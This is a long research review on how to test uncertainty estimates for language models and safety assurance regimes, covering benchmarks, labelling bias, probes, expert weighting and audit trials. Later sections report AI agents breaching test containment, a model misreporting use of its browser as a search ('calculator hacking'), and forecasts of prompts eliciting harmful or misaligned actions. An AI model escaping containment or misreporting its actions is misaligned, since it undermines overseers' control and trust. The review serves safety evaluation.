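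The ranking also depends on the model and the subject. Asking two small open models whether their own answers were true was mostly no better than chance, but stated confidence was the best method for GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, on multiple-choice questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had a ROC area of 0.884 on trivia questions with the small model Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.664 for output probability. On medical questions the two were nearly equal (0.688 and 0.690). *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that, for the model Qwen3 8B, semantic entropy did better than a trained probe on trivia (0.816 to 0.769) but worse on multiple-choice questions (0.637 to 0.698).

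A method can also have low calibration error but rank answers poorly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the method BSDetector had a lower calibration error than five alternatives. However, its ROC area was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from ranking the answers at random.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four question sets and four models, including the newer GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best throughout, though methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions.

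Wang and Zhang used 500 questions for each combination of model and question set, but an accurate model gives few wrong answers to detect. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 89% of the trivia questions correctly, which left only about 55 errors. With that many errors, a ROC area of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but the top few of 24 methods on one question set could easily change places if the test were repeated. An average over all 16 combinations is more reliable.

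*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven benchmarks and found that the best method also depended on how many false alarms a user would tolerate. When users could wrongly flag only 1–3% of correct answers, the best methods mostly either used word probabilities or used labelled data to combine signals. Word probabilities and agreement between repeated answers can both fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, and averaging the two would not expose the error.

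### How a flawed correctness label can favour one method

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually label them as right or wrong automatically. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word long. It makes up one sixth of the model's answer and all of the reference, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of these two shares:

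2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

Researchers who treat scores below 0.3 as errors would label this correct answer as wrong.

Output probability has a similar bias against long answers. If a model gives every word a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 and a six-word answer has a probability of about 0.53 (0.9⁶). The method therefore assigns low confidence to the same long answers that ROUGE-L tends to label as wrong, and it appears to detect errors even when those answers are correct.

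Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that labelling errors of this kind can change the ranking of methods, while random ones normally don't. Write a for the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b for the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to a method's scores, their formula simplifies to

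measured ROC area − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true ROC area − 0.5)

Random errors shrink every method's advantage over chance by the same factor, and the methods' ranking stays the same as long as a + b is above 1.

A bias shared by a confidence score and the labelling procedure can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. A model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and ten of each are wrong. A score that rates short answers higher has a true ROC area of 0.50, so it is useless. Another score, unrelated to length, has a true area of 0.70. Now suppose the labelling procedure wrongly marks half of the 40 correct long answers as errors. Every answer marked correct is still correct, but only half of those marked wrong are wrong. The measured area of the length score rises to 0.71, while that of the useful score falls to 0.60. Adding more questions with the same labelling bias would make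 the wrong ranking look more certain.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real data. They scored eight methods with seven ways of labelling correctness, on four models and four question sets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Answer length alone did about as well as real methods under labels based on word overlap, but it came last when language models judged correctness. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other labelling methods did.

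*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows a reversal for the model Mistral 7B on questions from real Google searches. Perplexity is output probability adjusted for length, and Eigenscore measures how similar the model's internal activity is across samples.

| Method | ROC area with ROUGE-L labels | ROC area with a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
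| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. (The paper describes the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the higher one, it is 31%.)

The judge made errors too. The researchers had people check 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. People marked as correct about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L had marked wrong and about 26% of those that the judge had marked wrong. Both rates are probably lower for answers not chosen this way.

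*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple measures of answer length can match semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last, but the two studies used different measures. One measure in *The Illusion of Progress* was the standard deviation of answer length, which would be a crude measure of agreement if it was calculated across repeated answers to the same question.

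Length bias is unlikely to explain why output probability did best on short answers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues compared answers of similar length within each row of their results, and they labelled most answers with AlignScore, a trained model whose scores Santilli and colleagues found to be independent of length. Other shared biases are harder to rule out. For example, if the same model judges the answers and produces the confidence scores, its mistakes may affect both. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human ratings before using it on a new task. That check should also test whether the judge's errors are related to the scores of the methods being compared.

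### Adding a new probe to an existing toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied whether a newer kind of probe, built on sparse autoencoders, was worth adding to researchers' existing ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which should make it easier to train a probe from little or poor data. The probes in this study predicted facts about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, rather than whether a model's answer was right.

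The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions and trained five conventional types of probe, including logistic regression, on the internal activity of the model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the highest area under the ROC curve (AUC) on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with sparse-autoencoder probes among the choices. The difference in test AUC measures how much someone who already had the conventional probes would gain by adding the sparse-autoencoder probes.

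With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Noisy validation data can cause this. Suppose a conventional probe has a true ROC area of 0.90, a sparse-autoencoder probe has 0.89, and each validation estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sparse-autoencoder probe will look better about 24% of the time, and choosing it will lower the true ROC area by 0.01. How often a method is selected is therefore poor evidence that it helps.

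A method that loses on average can still improve a toolkit. If a new probe is worse by 0.02 on nine datasets and better by 0.09 on a tenth, its average is 0.009 lower. But someone who can use validation data to recognise the tenth dataset, and uses the new probe only there, gains 0.009 on average. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such gains where they expected the new probes to do best, with as few as two training examples or with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers. Their selection procedure chose the new probes on up to 40 datasets, but they still found no meaningful average gain.

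Validation data would be a poor guide when the training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, so the new probes were compared directly with logistic regression in those cases. The new probes did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test texts differed. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

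Strengthening the baseline also changed the result. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes over conventional probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse-autoencoder probes used the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the conventional probes were also given a good method for using the whole text. (These percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions a sample of 60.) Most of the apparent improvement had come from using more text. Bricken and colleagues had also let their conventional probes use the whole text, but by a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

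Scoring against the original labels may have undervalued the sparse-autoencoder probes on one dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of those labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse-autoencoder feature matched the majority more often than logistic regression did. When the majority's answers were used as the labels for all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders are useless for other purposes, and other types of autoencoder or probe might do better.

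Users can also combine several scores. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, adding a trained probe to semantic entropy lowered the area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.2 3B on all three question sets, for example from 0.884 to 0.863 on trivia. The probe slightly raised the area under the precision–recall curve. All these changes were small compared with the sampling error.

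Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, had more success with simple classifiers that combine several existing scores with whether the model answered similar questions correctly. These classifiers consistently outperformed the individual scores. Mbacke and colleagues point out that anyone deploying a confidence score has to test it first on labelled data from their own task, so the data for training such a classifier already exist. A team deciding whether to adopt a new score could train the classifier with and without it and compare the two on held-out questions.

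## Retrospective studies that compare past assessments with what happened

Researchers can test confidence scores for a model's answers by marking thousands of the answers right or wrong. The nearest equivalent for a whole system is its record in use. Graydon and Holloway propose compiling a large historical record of safety arguments and the accidents and incidents that followed. They argue that if systems with higher assessed confidence did not have fewer accidents, the technique used to assess confidence would not be measuring it.

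This test is a minimum requirement, and a technique could pass it and still be worse than the alternatives. For example, if developers' years of experience predict accidents better than the technique does, a regulator would do better to use years of experience. Failing the test is also weak evidence against a technique when accidents are rare. With two accidents among 40 systems, even an accurate technique might show no correlation with accidents.

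### Designing the study

Suppose a regulator holds the safety arguments for 300 industrial control systems, and 15 of the systems had a serious incident within five years of approval. Researchers want to know whether a new confidence technique would have picked out those 15 better than the grades the regulator's reviewers gave at the time.

The researchers should fix the list of systems, the five-year period and the definition of a serious incident before they learn which systems had one. Someone who already knows the outcomes can easily find a reason to exclude an awkward case. The researchers then recover the reviewers' original grades from the files, and analysts apply the new technique to each argument as it stood on the day of approval. Using a later version would be unfair because engineers may have revised it in response to an incident.

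The analysts should not know what happened to any of the systems, because someone who knows that a valve failed will notice how little evidence there was about valves. Well-known accidents are hard to hide, so the researchers should ask the analysts which systems they recognised and repeat the comparison without those. If the analyst is a language model, its training data may include accounts of the accident. Removing the system's name may not stop those accounts from affecting the model's analysis, so it is safer to use incidents that happened after the training data ended.

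Analysing all 300 arguments may take too much work. A colleague outside the analysis team could instead select all 15 systems that had incidents and a random 60 of the other 285, which cuts the work to a quarter. If the technique's true ROC area is 0.70, the standard error rises only from about 0.077 to 0.082. Incidents are four times as common in this sample as in the population, so any check of calibration has to give each system without an incident a weight of 4.75.

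Even with all 300 systems, the 95% interval for the ROC area would run from about 0.55 to 0.85, because there are only 15 incidents. Researchers can get more data by counting minor incidents, but operators differ in the share they report. If a careful operator reports 90% of its incidents and a careless one reports 30%, the careless operator will report a third fewer even if it has twice as many. An accurate technique will then appear to rank the two operators in the wrong order. Counting events that equipment logs automatically, such as emergency shutdowns, avoids this problem. Researchers should also divide incident counts by hours of use, since a system that runs all day has more chances to fail.

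Confidentiality creates a different bias, because the companies that volunteer their safety arguments are probably those with good ones. The sample may therefore contain few of the weak arguments that a technique is supposed to detect. A regulator that already holds every argument could avoid this by running the study internally and publishing only the totals.

### Rejected systems and repaired flaws

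If people acted on the assessments, some of the best evidence about those assessments is missing from the record. Suppose a regulator uses a confidence technique to make decisions about 1,000 systems.

| Assessed confidence | Systems | Number that would fail in use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 (2%) | Accept |
| Medium | 300 | 15 (5%) | Accept |
| Low | 100 | 30 (30%) | Reject |

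The rejections prevent 30 of the 57 failures, but nobody observes those 30. The technique's ROC area is 0.78 over all 1,000 systems and only 0.61 over the 900 that enter service. A study of the accident record would therefore underestimate the technique. Researchers can recover a little of the missing evidence if another country's regulator accepted some of the rejected systems.

Repairs can distort the record even more. Suppose engineers repair the 100 low-confidence systems, and their failure rate falls from 30% to 1%. The systems with the lowest confidence now have the best safety record, so the technique seems to rank systems backwards because engineers acted on its results. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the assessment of the repaired version and counting each flaw that engineers confirmed before a repair as a success for the original assessment.

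Applying a new technique to old arguments avoids these distortions for the new technique, which had no influence at the time, but is unfair to the old one. Suppose 100 systems each had a dangerous flaw, reviewers found 70 of the flaws, and engineers repaired them. The other 30 systems later had accidents. A new technique that finds half of all flaws, whether or not reviewers found them, would detect 15 of those 30. The reviewers detected none of the 30, so the new technique appears far better, although it finds 50% of all flaws and the reviewers found 70%. A fair study needs the arguments that engineers first submitted, before any repairs.

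### Models that predict the next software failure

Software testing provides outcomes much faster. A program under test may fail dozens of times, and each failure can be used to check a prediction. Software reliability models use the times between past failures to predict how long the program will run before it fails again. They assume that the program becomes more reliable as engineers fix its bugs.

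The models differ in what they assume about the bugs. *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) analyses several models, including the Jelinski–Moranda model, which assumes that every bug contributes equally to the failure rate. If a program began with 20 bugs that each cause 0.001 failures per hour, fixing ten lowers the rate from 0.02 to 0.01, and the expected time to the next failure is then 100 hours. Littlewood's model allows some bugs to cause failures more often than others. Testers tend to find those bugs first, so early repairs lower the failure rate more than later ones.

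Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, point out that different models can give very different predictions, so users need to know which of them to trust. The usual way to find out is to replay the failures in order. Before each one, every model sees only the earlier failures and states a probability distribution for the time to the next. Suppose model A expects the next failure after 100 hours on average, model B expects it after 300, and it happens after 250. If both use an exponential distribution, the probability densities that they gave to this result are

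A: (1/100) × e^(−250/100) = 0.00082

B: (1/300) × e^(−250/300) = 0.00145

B assigned the result 1.8 times as much probability density. Multiplying such ratios over successive failures is equivalent to comparing the models' log scores. After ten failures like this one, the product would be nearly 300 to 1 in favour of B.

Testers can also check for a consistent bias. A put the probability of a failure within 250 hours at 92%, and B put it at 57%. If a model's predictions are right, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many failures. If most are near 100%, the program is lasting longer than the model predicts. Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, reports that the models' predictions differed markedly on real data and that correcting them for past errors of this kind sometimes made them more accurate.

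Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues give users a way to choose the most suitable model for a particular program, rather than trying to identify the model that is best in general. Choosing whichever model has predicted a program best so far is itself a method, and researchers could test on many programs whether it does better on average than always using the same model.

There is no such series of outcomes for a single safety argument, since it usually supports one decision about a system that engineers expect never to fail badly. Past accuracy may also no longer predict future accuracy when conditions change. A model that predicted a program's failures well during testing could predict them poorly once customers use the program differently.

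### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

When the quantity of interest will not be known for years, researchers can test experts on related questions whose answers are available sooner. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a procedure for combining expert judgements, each expert gives probability ranges for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts will know but the experts do not. The model gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. The baseline is a plain average of all the experts' distributions.

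The score is statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance of results at least as bad as the expert's if the expert's probabilities were right. For example, if three of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that chance is about 7%. Information measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are, so narrower ranges score higher. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, so a method that identifies the good ones could help considerably.

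Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on those 33 studies, commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights from about 80% of the questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the scores over every such split.

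| | Same questions used to set and test the weights | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights beat equal weights | 32 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Average ratio of the two scores (geometric mean) | 3.36 | 1.44 |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins in 33 would happen less than once in a thousand times. The advantage is probably real, then, but much smaller than it appears in the first column. In one study, from San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used to set the performance weights. On held-out questions, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights.

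On held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was about 25% lower. Multiplying the two scores still favors performance weighting, because the gain in informativeness outweighs the loss in accuracy. A safety regulator more worried about overconfidence than about wide ranges might reasonably prefer equal weights.

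The strength of the result also depends on the split. Performance weights won in at least 19 of the 33 studies at every training size tested, from 10% to 90% of the questions, but never in more than 26. Colson and Cooke chose 80% for sensible reasons, mainly that it makes the weights more stable and closer to those an actual study would use. Cooke also devised the method he was testing. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues found a similar success rate, with wins in 45 of 62 studies, although Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of the same software.

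Critics had obtained less favourable results. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

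Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. He imagines two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so their weighted average is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good, and the average becomes

(4/5) × 80% + (1/5) × 20% = 68%

The combined forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Each head also gets a low probability when it is the toss removed, so the weights seem to predict every toss badly.

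This example depends on the record being exactly balanced. If the tosses were eight heads and two tails, the procedure would score the weights too highly, since a fair coin won't keep landing heads that often. The procedure gives the right expected log score for weights based on nine tosses when averaged over all the records that ten fair tosses could produce. The Classical Model's own score is not a simple average over questions, so it could still be biased, but the coin example doesn't prove it. A stronger objection is that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more.

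Cooke also objects to scoring experts with the Brier score, because an expert who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether 50 or 100 of 100 tosses land heads. Comparing that expert with others would still reveal the error. If all 100 landed heads, an expert who had said 90% each time would average 0.01 per toss, which is better than the 0.25 average of the expert who said 50%.

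All these results concern calibration questions, because researchers seldom observe the quantities that the studies were meant to estimate. The weights help with those quantities only if the experts who do better on calibration questions also estimate the quantities better. Assurance researchers could use the same approach to weight the confidence figures that assessors have to supply. For example, an assessor might predict the results of 20 tests that a laboratory is about to run, and the accuracy of those predictions would determine how much weight the assessor's other figures get. However, accuracy on next month's tests may be a poor guide to accuracy on a rare catastrophe.

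### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

AI developers release models often and can observe billions of conversations, so they can compare predictions with outcomes much sooner than a nuclear regulator can. But a test of 1,000 prompts may miss a behaviour that appears once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated such risks by measuring how close each test prompt came to producing the behaviour.

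A prompt that a model refuses almost every time may still have a one in a million chance of drawing out a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, if Q(n) is 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² at n = 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or 10%, at n = 100,000. In practice, the method fits this relationship to the ten highest values in the test.

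Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities.

| | New method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
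| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Its lead was larger in forecasting how often a prompt would make the model more likely than not to choose a misaligned action, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten against 4.10 for the other method. The two methods had similar errors on averages over sets of ten questions about such actions.

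The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger sample from the same prompt generator, so the results show only how well the method works when the scale changes. In real use, people also ask about new things and attackers adapt to the model, but Jones and colleagues leave those changes to later research.

### Rates predicted before release and observed after it

In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind as their forecast, and later compared it with the rate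 in real conversations.

They compared these forecasts with two baselines. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covered only nine categories of disallowed content. The other assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and froze the forecasts before inspecting the outcomes, although the forecasts included a software update made after the model's release.

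| Change in the real rate | Simulation closer than existing tests | Simulation closer than the previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The simulation beat the existing tests, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). There was no significant evidence that it beats assuming no change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues emphasise its better results in categories where the rate changed substantially, but nobody knows before release which those will be. Even in those categories, eight or more wins out of 11 would happen about 11% of the time if each category were a coin toss.

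The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, which the assumption of no change cannot do. Across the releases studied, there were 13 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold and both the simulation and the existing tests gave a prediction. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the existing tests in seven. A developer who wants warning of which problems are getting worse could therefore find the simulation useful even if its estimates of the rates are no better.

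Over three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But repeating the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and common problems tend to remain common.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools respond. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

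They also think that a roughly constant bias explains some of the cases where the simulation predicted less accurately than assuming no change. If so, simulating the old model as well might remove that bias. Suppose the old model's real rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 for the old model and 15 for the new one. Taken directly, the simulation predicts a fall from 20 to 15. Multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates (15/10) instead predicts a rise to 30. Comparing this adjusted forecast with the assumption of no change on future releases would take little extra work.

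Several general threats to retrospective studies apply here. Only released models have observed rates, so the study can't show how well the simulation would have identified a model too dangerous to release. If a developer fixes a problem because of a forecast, the forecast will look wrong. The same model graded the replies before and after release, so if it overlooks half of the misbehaviour both times, the forecasts can match the observed rates and both be too low. The researchers say their automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model that had it, but they made that claim after the problem was known and describe it as limited evidence. The simulation can also miss disasters too rare to appear in its sample, such as one that happens once in ten million conversations.

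Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For 95% of the predictions, the error was no more than about 11-fold. They also ranked five models separately within each category of misbehaviour, so that the difference between common and rare problems wouldn't inflate the result. The average rank correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.57, so public data help show which models are worse. But the errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. WildChat contains few such conversations.

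### Agents that acted outside their test boundaries

In 2026, AI developers reported incidents in which agents acted outside the boundaries set for them during tests. Each was a failure of assurance, because somebody had wrongly judged the boundary adequate. One failure refutes a claim that a containment method always works, and investigators can learn from it how the method failed.

The incident reports do not show how often the method fails, because they do not include the number of comparable tests developers ran. Four incidents would be a failure rate of 20% if there had been 20 tests, but 0.2% if there had been 2,000. The reports also include only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so a developer with better monitoring may appear to have worse containment. Even a known failure rate of 20% would not show that the method is worse than an alternative, which might have failed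 in 40% of the same tests.

An incident can still be strong evidence against a very confident assessment if there is a known upper limit on the number of tests. Suppose an assessor gave each test a one in 10,000 chance of a breach, and there were at most 100 tests. The chance of at least one breach would then be at most about 1%, so a single breach would be good reason to distrust the assessor's figure.

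Developers could obtain the missing number by keeping a register. Before each test, they would record the containment method, the estimated probability of a breach and how long the agents will run. After every test, including those without a breach, they would record the outcome. If several developers used the same form and different containment methods, researchers could start to compare the methods. The comparison could be biased, however, because developers may use the strictest methods for their most dangerous models.

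Incidents can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after broadly similar incidents, and used the observed failures to build new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations made the model behave more safely in use. However, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards in the same period, so the improvement may have had several causes, which makes it weaker evidence that the evaluations measure something real. A fair test of the evaluations would also use only incidents that happened after OpenAI designed them.

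## Field trials and natural experiments on whole assurance regimes

A regulator that requires audits or safety cases is choosing a whole regime of rules about who assesses a system, who pays the assessors, what they may see and what happens when they find a problem. A regime can fail even if every assessment is accurate, for instance because developers ignore the findings. It can also do harm by taking engineers away from more useful work. Testing a regime therefore means comparing the harm under it with the harm when organisations spend the same effort another way.

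### The evidence on safety cases

Habli and colleagues found very little research showing that money and effort improve safety more when spent on safety cases than on other safety work. The main study, written for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on interviews about people's own experience and on earlier publications, few of them systematic. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues consider these little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare. There are also credible alternatives, such as standards that specify exactly what engineers should do for one type of product. Habli and colleagues conclude only that the value of safety cases is open to question.

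Statistical tests usually check whether the data are compatible with no effect. Habli and colleagues think this is the wrong question for safety cases, because hardly anyone could believe that safety cases have no effect. Writing one costs money, which probably comes out of other safety work, and it influences what engineers regard as good practice. A regulator would learn nothing new from a result that only ruled out zero effect. Regulators need to know whether the effect is good or bad, and how it compares with that of the alternatives.

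They also want researchers to test rival theories of how safety cases work, including negative ones. For example, one theory might be that writing the argument exposes gaps in the engineers' knowledge, which leads them to investigate and change the design. A rival might be that engineers write the argument after the design is finished, so it adds cost without changing the design. Researchers could begin to tell these theories apart within months by counting the design changes prompted by problems in the argument.

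Studies that measure accidents take much longer. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that an existing aviation standard requires. The final outcome would be safety events caused by software over five years. If 10% of systems had such an event under one approach and 5% under another, a study would need about 430 systems per approach for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The outline therefore includes an earlier outcome that researchers could measure with surveys, interviews and observation, namely how well engineers understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards.

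The outline also allows for the answer to differ between systems. One of its hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional braking software but reduces safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Nobody has run the study, and Habli and colleagues expect it to be expensive.

Evidence about the intermediate steps can't replace evidence about accidents. A safety case might improve engineers' understanding and still make the system more dangerous if paying for it meant less testing.

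### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a large trial of an assurance regime in another field, pollution auditing, which they ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the control group paid 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

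The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

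The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare audited readings with independent ones in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the independent engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
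| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently under each, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed system, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the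 extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had other high readings and a record of violations.

The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Reported pollution in that group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts not to work on their own. For example, a fixed fee does little good if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor.

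The trial compared two ways of organising audits, so it also can't show whether auditing is better than a different use of the money. The reformed system cost more, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. But a regulator might have gained more by spending the $1,300 on its own inspections. They ran a separate trial of more frequent inspections alongside this one, and comparing the two reforms at equal cost would come closer to showing which is the better use of the money.

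### What carries over to AI audits

The Gujarat trial shows that a regulator can randomise an audit regime and use independent measurements to check the auditors. The trial depended on the regulator's cooperation. 3ie, which funds such evaluations, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator approved the reforms under study and had members on the study team.

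AI evaluation also has this conflict of interest, because developers have so far chosen their own outside evaluators and some pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. But the trial is only limited evidence that this payment will bias Accenture's findings, because it tested payment together with three other changes.

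The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and had a financial reason to report it falsely, so better incentives could fix most of the problem. AI evaluators may honestly report that a model is safe because no available test reveals its fault, and a bonus for accuracy won't give them a better test. Checking the evaluators is also harder, because two teams who examine the same model may find different faults if they look in different places, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings.

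Plants also had a reason to act on honest audits, because the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of them in the year before the trial. A voluntary AI audit might identify a problem just as accurately but lead to no change. Finally, there are far fewer leading AI developers than there were plants in the trial, so randomising whole developers would give very imprecise results.

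### Difference-in-differences and staggered adoption

When researchers cannot randomise a regime, they can use differences in when organisations adopt it. Suppose one group of AI developers starts annual audits in 2028 and another in 2029. The table shows invented numbers of serious incidents per million hours of use. In this example, half of all incidents are discovered without audits and 80% with them.

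| | 2027 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, actual incidents | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Late group, actual incidents | 10 | 9 | −1 |
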